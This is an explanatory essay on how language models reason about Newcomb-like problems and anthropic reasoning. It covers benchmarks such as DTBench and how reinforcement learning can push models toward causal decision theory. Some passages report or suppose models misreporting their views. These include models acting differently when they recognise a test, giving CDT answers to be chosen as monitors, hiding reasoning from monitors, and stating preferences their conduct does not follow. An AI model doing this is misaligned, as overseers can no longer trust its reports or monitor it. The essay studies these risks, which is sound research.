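| | AI doesn't know its place among the observers | AI knows its birth rank among them |
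|---|---|---|
| **SSA** | p × N | p |
| **SIA** | p × N² | p × N |

An AI that uses SSA and knows its birth rank gives a thousandth of the weight to a future that is a thousand times larger. This cancels the larger payoff, so the future's size doesn't affect its expected value. An AI that uses SIA and doesn't know its place counts the size twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff.

Olum used a similar stranger to defend SIA, in a passage that Bostrom and Ćirković quote. A stranger asks you for $1 and promises $10 tomorrow. You refuse, and would still refuse if he promised $10 million. To be safe from every such offer, you must think him less likely to pay in proportion to the size of the promise. Olum suggested that we might likewise consider a universe less likely in proportion to its size, which would cancel the philosopher's trillion-to-one odds. Bostrom and Ćirković reply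 that cosmologists don't favor small universes in this way. The discount also can't both cancel SIA's preference for large universes and protect against the stranger's offers. If p falls in proportion to 1/N, then p × N² still grows with N, so anyone could exploit an AI that follows SIA by telling it a story with a large enough N.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas nevertheless present a serious case for letting tiny probabilities dominate. Suppose you can save one life for certain, and you swap that for a 99% chance of saving ten. The swap seems an improvement, and so does each later one that multiplies the payoff by ten and the probability by 0.99. After 2,000 swaps, you have a chance of about two in a billion of saving 10²⁰⁰⁰ lives. If every swap was an improvement, and a series of improvements leaves you better off, then the final gamble is better than saving one life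 for certain. To refuse it, you must either turn down one of the swaps or deny that a series of improvements always leaves you better off.

Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism on other grounds. He argues that an agent who rejects it must sometimes let her choice depend on things she cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. This is because an agent who gives extra lives less weight when the total is already high needs to know the total before she can value one more.

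The two usual ways of turning down such gambles both have drawbacks. An agent can put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. If the limit equals the value of saving a trillion lives, the stranger's offer is worth at most a trillion × 10⁻²⁰, or a hundred-millionth of a life, but the agent then sees no benefit in saving two trillion people rather than one trillion. The agent can instead ignore any probability below, say, one in ten million. But a thousand separate dangers just below that threshold add up to a risk of nearly one in 10,000, and the agent would take no precautions against any of them. Carlsmith doubts that anyone will find a principled line between fastening a seat belt and paying the stranger.

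Carlsmith's strongest argument on the other side is that fanaticism undermines itself. An agent who lets tiny chances of huge payoffs dominate her choices has no reason to consider only finite payoffs. Any chance of an infinite payoff has infinite expected value and outweighs everything finite. But a 90% chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite payoff then have the same expected value, so the agent can no longer rank her options. An AI that follows SIA would reach this point quickly, because a simple version of SIA makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers.

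Carlsmith suggests going slowly with such reasoning rather than ignoring it, and trying to reach a wiser civilisation that can understand these questions better. Christiano would similarly leave them to later thinkers. But Carlsmith makes an exception for some questions, including whether we are in a simulation, because if we are, the wiser people who would answer them may never exist.

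## What tests of current models can and cannot find

Developers can describe a rare situation to a model and ask what to do, without waiting for the situation to arise. They can ask a capability question, about what a given theory recommends, which has a right answer. They can also ask an attitude question, about what the model itself would choose. If the theories disagree about the case, the model's answer shows which of them it favours there, but there is no answer that every side would accept as correct.

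### DTBench

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a test with 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen built it after raising money on Manifund to study how AI reasons about decision theory. The questions are all multiple-choice and concern agents that face accurate predictions of their own behaviour or deal with near-copies of themselves. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and Cooper checked every one.

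Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that random guessing would get 40% of the 407 capability questions right. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, or about 399. A few of those answers may have come from Claude Opus 5, which the team used when Fable 5 refused a question.

A score this high suggests that Fable 5 will seldom misapply a theory, as an AI would if it took one box for a $1,001 prize because "EDT recommends one-boxing". But the score doesn't show which theory the model follows, since a model can work out what CDT recommends without following it. It also doesn't show whether the eight or so wrong answers are scattered across the test or all concern the same rare type of problem.

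### Judging arguments and staying consistent

Cooper and colleagues combine DTBench's capability questions with two other benchmarks to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. It measures how well models reason about questions where evidence is scarce and nobody can check the answer. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1, on a scale where guessing scores 0.

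The team estimates that the best achievable score is about 91. The largest part of the index, LMCA, tests how well models judge arguments about subjects such as decision theory and the risks of AI. Experts don't rate these arguments identically, so even an ideal judge would match their ratings imperfectly and score about 85. The ceiling is therefore

0.6 × 85 (LMCA) + 0.2 × 100 (consistency) + 0.2 × 100 (DTBench) = 91

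If Opus 5 got full marks on DTBench, it earned 53.6 of the 71 points available on the other two benchmarks, or about three-quarters. By this measure, models are better at working out what a theory implies than at judging the arguments for and against it. A model would need to be able to judge those arguments to notice that its own theory is mistaken.

LMCA largely measures how closely a model agrees with one researcher. It contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short statements of a position. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', and Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. For about 50 arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then discussed them for several hours. Where more than one person rated an argument, they agreed with each other more closely than models agreed with them. This suggests that the ratings weren't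 careless, but people in the same small field could still share a mistake.

The third benchmark, ACCoRD, tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Researchers put related questions to separate instances of the same model and check the answers against a rule of logic or probability. For example, one instance might give a 30% chance that we live in a simulation, and another a 40% chance that we live in a simulation run by our descendants. The model fails because the second claim implies the first and so can't be more likely. ACCoRD has nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, all written by models, but the index uses only the 567 that the team checked by hand.

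This method can expose an error without anyone deciding which theory is right. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, researchers could ask three instances how likely heads is when Beauty wakes, how likely it is that today is Monday, and how likely heads is once she learns that it is Monday. The third answer should equal the probability of "heads and Monday" divided by the probability of Monday. If the coin lands heads, Beauty wakes only on Monday, so the third answer should equal the first divided by the second.

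| | Heads on waking | Monday | Heads, given Monday | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thirder** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Yes |
| **Halfer (Lewis)** | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | Yes |
| **"Double halfer"** | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | No |

Double halfers know this and dispute that the ordinary rule applies to beliefs about where one is in time. Thirders and Lewisian halfers both pass, although at most one of the two positions is right. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as a reason to distrust a model on a subject, but consistent answers are much weaker evidence in its favour, because a model that applied one mistaken principle everywhere would get a perfect score.

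### More capable models reject CDT more often

In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with better scores on capability questions also favoured EDT more often on attitude questions. Anthropic got the same result with its own recent models, and also found that both scores rose when a model spent more effort on each question. The DTBench team looked for the same effect of effort in the newest models, but its data were too noisy for the team to conclude much.

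The team has since compared the link between capability and rejection of CDT across companies. The correlation is 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's, so in a straight-line fit, capability accounts for about 94% of the variation in attitude among Anthropic's models but only 30% among OpenAI's. The correlation for all models together is about 0.8, and leaving out Anthropic's models lowers it only to 0.78.

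For Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts attitude as well as capability does (0.97 for both). Anything Anthropic changed steadily from one model to the next could therefore have caused the trend.

Another possible explanation is that all models lean towards EDT equally, and the stronger ones are better at working out which answer fits that leaning. The team tested this using groups of capability and attitude questions, with each group about a single scenario. If this explanation were right, a model's overall ability would not help predict its attitude once you knew how well it understood that scenario. Overall ability still helped, so better understanding of the individual scenarios doesn't seem to be the full explanation.

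A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* ("The decision-theoretic behaviour of large language models in Newcomb-like problems"), found a similar preference with a different set of problems. The author generated 64 problems with an algorithm that varied the type of problem, the subject matter and the payoffs, and collected 5,760 responses from 15 models. On average, the models supported EDT 84% of the time.

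But the same models correctly answered 93.8% of questions about what EDT recommends and only 48.7% of those about CDT. A model that can't work out what CDT recommends can't reliably choose it, so some of the 84% may reflect poor understanding of CDT rather than a considered preference against it. Fable 5's DTBench score makes this explanation less likely for the best models.

### EDT or FDT?

The answers that DTBench counts as favourable to EDT are nearly always favourable to FDT as well. Its authors wrote the questions to separate CDT from EDT, and most situations that do so involve a copy or a predictor, where FDT sides with EDT. To tell the other theories apart, researchers need a pattern of answers across several problems:

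| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | XOR blackmail | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Two boxes | Smoke | Refuse | Don't pay |
| **EDT** | One box | Disputed | Pay | Don't pay |
| **Updateless EDT** | One box | Disputed | Refuse | Pay |
| **FDT** | One box | Smoke | Refuse | Pay |

DTBench has few problems like the smoking lesion, because defenders of EDT deny that their theory tells people not to smoke in realistic versions. It also has few like XOR blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. If three of the 130 attitude questions were like these two, switching a model from EDT to FDT would change its score by only about 2 percentage points.

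In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, one reader offered $256 to anyone who would add FDT's recommendations to the benchmark's dataset. The benchmark's developers said there that they tentatively plan to add questions that separate updateless theories from the rest. They don't expect to separate FDT from updateless EDT, because they know of no case where everyone would agree that the two differ.

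Anthropic looked for the pattern in the written reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's weights but has fewer safeguards. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend:

- In 90 it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they favoured over CDT's.
- In 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it followed FDT in 10.

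A follower of EDT would have chosen the same answers in the first group, and a follower of CDT would have chosen most of those in the second. Only FDT, or something like it, fits both groups. A model that chose at random would choose FDT's answer at least 10 times out of 12 only about 2% of the time, but that figure assumes the 12 transcripts are independent, and some may concern the same problem. Anthropic also had no expert judgement of what FDT recommends in each case, so the counts rely on the model's own interpretation of the theory.

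Opus 4.7's answers fit FDT less well. Yudkowsky suggested that someone who knew the field could spot an FDT-like pattern in a model's answers to the classic dilemmas. The benchmark's developers then reviewed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, after excluding some that also tested other things. They thought EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all recommended the same answer in 13 of the 17, so a hidden preference for FDT can't explain why the model departed from EDT on those questions. Ordinary EDT differed from both of the other theories in only two. One question was unclear, and the last mentioned EDT by name.

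The omitted questions show how hard it is to isolate an attitude. In one, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make a new agent behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the model being tested has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a CDT answer. But it could equally have said no because it thought assistants needn't raise every philosophical issue with their users.

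### One box and one-third

Early in 2026, someone asked seven leading models, each from a different company, for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty. All seven took one box and answered one-third. The tester then told them that the prize in the opaque box had fallen from $1 million to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, Gemini became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer.

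Switching to two boxes was the better response if the predictor is right 99% of the time, as DeepSeek assumed. Under EDT, one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $991, and two are worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010. FDT gives the same figures, and CDT favours two boxes anyway. Grok did nearly the same sum and still took one box, which is a mistake under all three theories. Claude argued that its answer shouldn't change because it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000, but that is true only if the predictor is almost perfect. Changing one number revealed an error that does not show up in the famous version, and that can be identified without settling the dispute between the theories.

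A model that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and answers one-third in Sleeping Beauty may seem to have the combination of views that loses money in the Sleeping Beauty bets. In those bets, an EDT thirder accepts a bet at each waking that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads.

An updateless agent also takes one box, but she refuses this bet. She chooses her policy from Sunday's standpoint, where accepting loses 50 cents on average, and her credence on waking doesn't affect that calculation.

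She may still answer "one-third" when someone asks how likely heads is. Suppose the researchers give her a Brier penalty at each waking and she wants the lowest total. If her policy is to report a probability h for heads, her expected total penalty is

1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × 2 × h²

which is lowest when h is 1/3. For her, "one-third" is the best thing to report at every waking, and she doesn't feed it back into her bets. What protects her is being updateless, rather than the way FDT treats copies. An agent who first raised tails to 2/3 and then chose for both wakings at once would lose money whether she called herself a follower of EDT or of FDT.

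A model's answers to the two puzzles therefore don't show whether it would lose. Offering it the $3 bet would help, because the EDT thirder accepts the bet and the updateless agent refuses it, but the seven models were only asked to state their views.

For anthropic reasoning, researchers have little more than this kind of informal question. There seems to be no published benchmark for SSA and SIA comparable to DTBench for CDT and EDT. Sleeping Beauty alone is a poor substitute, because people can answer one-third without accepting SIA. A better test would also include the doomsday argument and the presumptuous philosopher. A model would not be following SIA if it answered one-third in Sleeping Beauty but rated early extinction 1,000 times more likely because of its birth rank and gave even odds to the physicists' two theories in the presumptuous philosopher. Researchers would want to know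 what it was following before letting it choose between a vaccination programme and a fund for the distant future.

The answer of one-third may not be stable either. The person who questioned the seven models found that Claude sometimes accepted the double halfer's position, with 55% confidence, after reading a series of posts that defended it.

### Famous puzzles and unfamiliar ones

A model may recognise a famous puzzle and recall what people have written about it. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* describes a similar informal test from 2025, in which every model took one box. A reader pointed out that some of them called the predictor "Omega", a name common on the LessWrong forum but rare among academic philosophers. When Mythos 5 recognised XOR blackmail, it also noted what "the expected answer" was.

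Agreement among models is weaker evidence when they were trained on the same texts. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave various models the 2020 PhilPapers survey. The models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. If seven models all choose one box in Newcomb's problem, their answers may therefore be closer to one piece of independent evidence than to seven.

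Changing a puzzle's story may change a model's answer. One of Opus 4.7's 13 unexplained departures from EDT came on a question with the same structure as the smoking lesion problem but a different story, where it chose the equivalent of not smoking. Six of the seven models questioned in early 2026 answered the original problem by name, and all six said they would smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its answer. Opus 4.7 wasn't one of them, so the comparison is only suggestive. Asking the same model both versions would be a better test.

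A small change in the instructions can also change a model's answer. In PhilBench, a set of philosophical questions for language models, Fable 5 took two boxes in Newcomb's problem under the default wording, but one box when it was told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and consider its own position. The person who ran the test concluded that models' replies partly reflect deference. Either answer could be the better guide to what Fable 5 would do in a real case, where nobody would be asking for its opinion.

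### Answers and conduct

DTBench records what models say they would do. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that people's stated preferences often differ from their behaviour and that language models show the same gap. It studies how the size of that gap depends on how researchers ask the questions.

Researchers can narrow the gap between tests and real decisions by making a model carry out what it chooses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gave twenty models from ten companies choices between tasks and then required them to do the tasks they chose. The models picked the short version of tedious tasks more often than the short version of creative ones. They also strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. These results don't concern decision theory, but the same method could be used to test it. Researchers could give two copies of a model real jobs and, without mentioning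 a game, see whether each spends effort on a result that would help only the other.

Kundu and colleagues had models make a move in a prisoner's dilemma rather than say which theory they preferred. The moves depended heavily on presentation. Claude Haiku 4.5 defected against a player described only as 100% similar, but generally cooperated when the similarity score was high and the prompt named the benchmark behind it. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the players' differences instead of their similarities. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable. It also made little difference whether the score supposedly came from Newcomb-like problems or from a survey of everyday interests.

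A follower of EDT should care how closely the other player's choice matches her own, and these changes in wording often carry little or no information about that. A model could therefore score well on DTBench, say it favours EDT, and still cooperate with the wrong players.

Each DTBench question describes the copy or the predictor and prompts the model to think about it, so the benchmark also can't show whether a model would notice the correlation on its own. An AI negotiating a contract, for example, might have to notice without being told that the other side is running the same model.

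### When the model knows it is a test

Anthropic says that Mythos 5's preference for FDT over EDT may partly reflect an awareness of being tested. If so, the same test score is compatible with very different behaviour in situations that don't look like tests. Suppose a model takes one box in 84% of test questions, and that whenever it recognises a test it takes one box because it thinks researchers expect that. If it recognises 60% of the questions as tests, it must take one box in 60% of the others, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. If it recognises 80%, it takes one box in only 20% of the others.

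Some models could also have a reason to hide their views. Given Anthropic's warning about using EDT-inclined models to monitor one another, a developer who tests models to predict their behaviour might give that job only to those that seem to favour CDT. A model could then improve its chance of being chosen by giving CDT's answers, whatever theory it followed. Nobody has reported this happening with DTBench.

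Reading the model's reasoning, as Anthropic did with the 102 transcripts, helps only if the reasoning accurately shows how the model reached its answer. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Neither that report nor Anthropic's July report on Opus 5 has a section on decision theory, so the count of transcripts is not repeated in either for a newer model.

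## Whether training creates the error and whether greater intelligence removes it

A language model picks up its decision-making habits from the text it learns from and from later training, rather than from a decision theory that developers write into it. One common kind of training pushes the model towards CDT when it plays against copies of itself.

### How rewards can favour CDT

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, a grader scores each attempt (a "run"), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring runs more likely. In one widely used method, a run counts as high-scoring if it scores above the average of its group.

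Suppose the task is the twin prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before: 1 each if both cooperate, 0 each if both defect, and 2 for a lone defector against −1 for a lone cooperator. Every run in a large group plays every other run, and a share c of them cooperates. Then:

- A cooperator scores c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1.
- A defector scores c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c.
- The group averages c × (2c − 1) + (1 − c) × 2c = c.

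A cooperator's score differs from the average by c − 1, which is at most zero, and a defector's differs by c, which is at least zero.

| Share cooperating | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average | Cooperator, relative | Defector, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| **0.5** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| **0.1** | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |

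Each round of training makes cooperation rarer, and the average score falls from 0.8 towards 0. The algorithm still works in the sense that the model improves against a fixed opponent. Against a copy frozen at 80% cooperation, a model that always defects scores 1.6, twice what it scored at the start. The gain disappears because the real opponent changes along with the model.

The algorithm holds c fixed when it compares the two acts, just as a follower of CDT uses the same P(s) for every act. It never compares a model that always cooperates, which earns 1, with a model that always defects, which earns 0. Subtracting the average doesn't cause the error, because a defector scores 1 more than a cooperator whatever c is. Training on the raw scores leads to the same result, with more random variation along the way.

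The pressure acts only when some runs defect. If every run in a group cooperates, they all score 1 and the model learns nothing from comparing them. At 99% cooperation, about 85% of groups of 16 runs contain no defector (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85), so a model that almost always cooperates at the start may keep doing so for a long time.

### The theory behind the result

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result about value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If such a learner settles on a policy and keeps trying every act now and then, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every act it recommends is the best available, given that the world has already responded to the policy.

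In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take one box, but not what she will do on a particular occasion. One-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But two-boxing is 5 better at every value of p, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take two, which earns 5. A learner that hardly ever experiments may still get stuck on one box, because it never finds out what two boxes would pay.

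Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever city he predicts you will be in. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo at random with equal chances. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching between the two cities.

Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving looks best. Once the car always drives carefully, they learn that it gives way and start to cut in front of it. The random trial measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of other drivers expecting it.

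The result depends on what the predictor can see. If she predicts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, even when the choice is partly random, one-boxing is followed by more money and an ordinary learner will learn this. This fits Demski's suspicion that CDT and EDT differ less than people think once agents learn from experience.

### Changing the score or the method

Developers can reverse the pressure by giving both players their combined score. Each player then gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A cooperator scores 2c + (1 − c) = 1 + c on average and a defector scores c, so cooperating always scores 1 more. AI companies probably use something like this when they train teams of agents to work on one task.

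Developers could also give both copies the same random seed, so that they always make the same choice. Both copies then score 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. Or the developers could use an evolution strategy, making small random changes to a model's weights, letting each altered version play against itself, and moving the weights towards the versions that score best. A version that cooperates with probability c earns c against itself, so the most cooperative versions score highest. A company that trains several models and releases the one whose copies work best together makes the same kind of comparison, even if it trained each model in the ordinary way.

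The grader's decision theory can also affect what the agent learns, as Oesterheld (2019) pointed out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. Suppose an overseer sees the agent take one box and scores the choice before anyone opens the box. If she follows EDT and trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time, she scores one-boxing far higher than two-boxing, and the agent learns to take one box. If she waits and scores the actual contents, the agent may learn to take two. A comment on *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* similarly argues that a system behaves like a follower of EDT if it learns to predict results from observed acts and then picks the act with the best predicted result.

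Training can influence anthropic reasoning in the same way. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of Sleeping Beauty experiments. A Brier penalty at every waking favours a forecast of 1/3 for heads, as before, but a single penalty per experiment favours 1/2. A developer could choose between them for convenience, without knowing that the choice favours one side of a philosophical dispute.

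### The Kimi experiment

In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported a test of whether this pressure changes a model's opinions as well as its moves. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 prompts. Each prompt described a one-off prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model with the same instructions. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. The prompts didn't contain words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

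At each of 70 steps, Kimi produced 16 runs per prompt, about 36,000 in all. The experimenters scored each run against the others in its group and reinforced it by the difference between its score and the group's average, as in the calculation above.

When they then asked Kimi which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and only 2 moved the other way. Damage from unusual training would probably have moved answers in both directions, so this looks like a real shift towards CDT. Of those 24 questions, only 3 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 3 were abstract, so the change had spread well beyond the game Kimi was trained on.

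Kimi's score on DTBench's capability questions hardly changed, remaining at nearly 90%. A developer who checked only whether the model understood decision theory would have missed the shift.

The change in opinion was also uneven. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 answers. Yet when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its written reasoning, it seemed to persuade itself that the forum's users are right to call cooperation rational.

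Learning to defect does not by itself show that a model has adopted CDT. Let a be the probability that the twin cooperates if you do, and b the probability that it cooperates if you defect. Under EDT you should cooperate only if 2a − 1 > 2b, so a must exceed b by more than 1/2. If you already know that you cooperate 80% of the time, you learn nothing new about your twin from your choice, so a and b are both 0.8 and EDT recommends defecting. Even if you think every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100% is equally likely, a is 2/3 and b is 1/3, a gap of only 1/3. Kimi could therefore have learned to defect and kept its preference for other theories, which makes the change in its abstract opinions more surprising than the defection.

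The experimenters built the simplest environment that would show the effect with few resources, and think it very unlikely that any company trains commercial models on near-copies of the twin prisoner's dilemma. When models train on realistic tasks with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, though there may be far more training. The experimenters have no good estimate of the overall effect, and think companies might easily override it with further training. They propose that one team try to produce the shift towards CDT in a realistic setting while another tries to prevent it.

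### Models that pursue reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen argues in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* (2026) that a model that cares only about the reward for its current task would follow CDT even outside such games. Training favours the acts that cause the most reward. If the model gave up some reward now because its choice was evidence of better results on other tasks, it would score worse, and further training would remove the habit.

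A model could in principle act as if it followed CDT during training to preserve a different theory for later use. But a model that pursues only its current reward has no reason to preserve anything beyond the current task. Mallen therefore expects it to keep following CDT in new situations.

He qualifies this conclusion, allowing that such a model might change its theory after long reflection, or might argue for EDT in a philosophical discussion because it expects a reward for doing so. He is also less sure about models that want influence over the future, which have a reason to care about more than the current score.

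One critic objected that pooling the rewards would train a cooperative policy. Mallen replied that pooling changes what a follower of CDT has reason to do, but not her decision theory. The pooled score works like the caring values that Schwarz would give his agents. A model trained this way might still defect against a copy as soon as it had a separate score. Another reader, on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that a model might notice that after release, unlike in training, its acts are evidence about its surroundings, and switch to FDT to get more reward. If training has stopped by then, nothing would correct the switch.

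All this applies only if models pursue reward. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. That makes Mallen's condition plausible, but a model can think about its grader without caring only about reward.

### A design that compares policies

Developers could also use a learner that compares whole policies from the start. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built one in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent considers a set of possible worlds without always assigning probabilities to them, and chooses the policy whose worst result is best. In a version of Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the other, it took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the same threshold the EDT formula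 gives.

The agent didn't learn to do this. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the result shows that the design can calculate the best policy, but not that it would discover a predictor from experience. The design has so far handled only small problems with single-step choices. Its caution also makes it perform much worse where dangers are rare. In one test, the agent chose between two levers, and in a few worlds one of them occasionally caused a disaster. When 99% of worlds were safe, the agent typically fell 39.6 points short of the best possible result, while an ordinary learner with accurate beliefs about the danger fell 0.4 points short.

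### What a follower of CDT would change about itself

If training does produce an AI that follows CDT, it might notice the problem and rewrite its own code. Suppose it learns on Monday that it will face two Newcomb problems later that week, each with the usual payoffs and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The first predictor will scan the AI's code on Tuesday, but the second already scanned it the day before, on Sunday.

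Her new code will cause Tuesday's prediction. Code that takes one box will earn $990,000 on average and code that takes both boxes will earn $11,000, so by her own theory she should write code that takes one box. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

Sunday's prediction is already fixed. If x is the probability that the second predictor filled the box, code that takes one box earns x × $1,000,000 on average, and code that takes both earns $1,000 more, so she writes code that takes both. A follower of FDT would say that this costs her $979,000 on average, but by her own calculation she gains $1,000.

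Researchers call the rewritten agent "son-of-CDT". It cooperates wherever the prediction or the copying happens after the change, and follows the old theory everywhere else:

| The other party | Son-of-CDT's choice |
|---|---|
| A predictor who scans the new code | One box |
| A predictor who scanned the old code | Two boxes |
| A copy made from the new code | Cooperate |
| A copy that split off before the change | Defect |
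| A distant civilisation that happens to reason alike | Defect |

Rewriting herself therefore removes the losses from future scans and copies, but not those involving distant civilisations, because no change she makes here can cause those civilisations to act differently.

Greater intelligence would help her find the best code faster, but it would not change the standard by which she judges the code. If she considers rewriting herself again, she will see nothing to gain from cooperating with a copy that split off before the first rewrite. The Manifund proposal by Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen calls son-of-CDT self-consistent and warns that more intelligence will not necessarily lead an agent to a better theory.

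Language models may not follow this path, because they aren't ideal agents who choose their own code. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, one participant expected companies to make their models cooperate with copies for commercial reasons, and another answered that son-of-CDT would satisfy every commercial need. The first thought models were unlikely to end up with son-of-CDT, because if training a model to defect made it favour CDT in general, training it to cooperate should make it favour EDT or FDT, the theories it has read about that recommend cooperation. The Kimi experiment gives this argument some support, but only for training to defect. Nobody there reported training a model to cooperate and then asking for its views on distant agents.

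### Why abler models reject CDT

More capable models favour CDT less, which is the opposite of what the training pressure and the self-consistency of CDT might suggest. At least four explanations are possible, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| **Better reasoning** | Abler models reject CDT on unfamiliar puzzles too, and change their answers when new payoffs call for it |
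| **Training text** | The preference depends on how much a model has read against CDT, and weakens on puzzles unlike the famous ones |
| **Copying between models** | Models trained on another model's answers acquire its preference later, along with its peculiar mistakes |
| **Deference** | Answers change with the views that the questioner seems to hold, and may not match conduct |

The first explanation fits the finding that Anthropic's models moved further from CDT when they spent more effort on each question, though extra effort also gives a model more time to recall text from its training data. But most human decision theorists take two boxes, so skill at the subject doesn't reliably lead people away from CDT.

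Training text probably explains part of the trend. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite theory, each named FDT 100 times out of 100. FDT has many supporters on LessWrong and few in philosophy departments. A model that rejected CDT through its own reasoning might at least occasionally have chosen EDT instead. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, the early-2026 test of seven models, only two switched to two boxes when the prize fell to $1,001, which also suggests that some of the others were repeating a familiar answer.

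Copying could spread a preference from one company's models to another's, since developers sometimes train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Some people suspect that Chinese companies have done this with Claude. The trend is nearly as strong without Anthropic's models, but that doesn't rule out copying, because models trained on Claude's answers would show it too. Copying also can't explain where Claude's preference came from.

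Two results are direct evidence of deference. Fable 5 changed its answer to Newcomb's problem when it was instructed to ignore the consensus among philosophers, and Kimi's view of cooperation depended on whether the question mentioned LessWrong. A person who asks a model about FDT probably likes it, so the question may hint at the answer they want. But deference can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi's opinions changed even though its training rewarded only its moves in games.

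Several of these causes may operate together. To separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of reading, a developer could train two versions of a model on the same material, but with all discussion of decision theory removed for one version, and then give both new problems. If the version that had never read about FDT still came to reject CDT as it grew more capable, better reasoning would be the likely cause.

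None of the four explains why training with several agents hasn't pushed the leading models towards CDT. One of DTBench's developers takes the trend as evidence that companies aren't yet doing much of the training that would have this effect. Training agents as a team with pooled rewards would push models away from CDT. A more worrying possibility is that the models follow CDT when they act but have learned to say something else. Another participant in the discussion wanted a benchmark that records what models do in real decisions, and predicted that their choices would match their stated preference for FDT. If more capable models praise FDT but still defect against their copies whenever each is scored separately, Mallen's account would better predict their behaviour.
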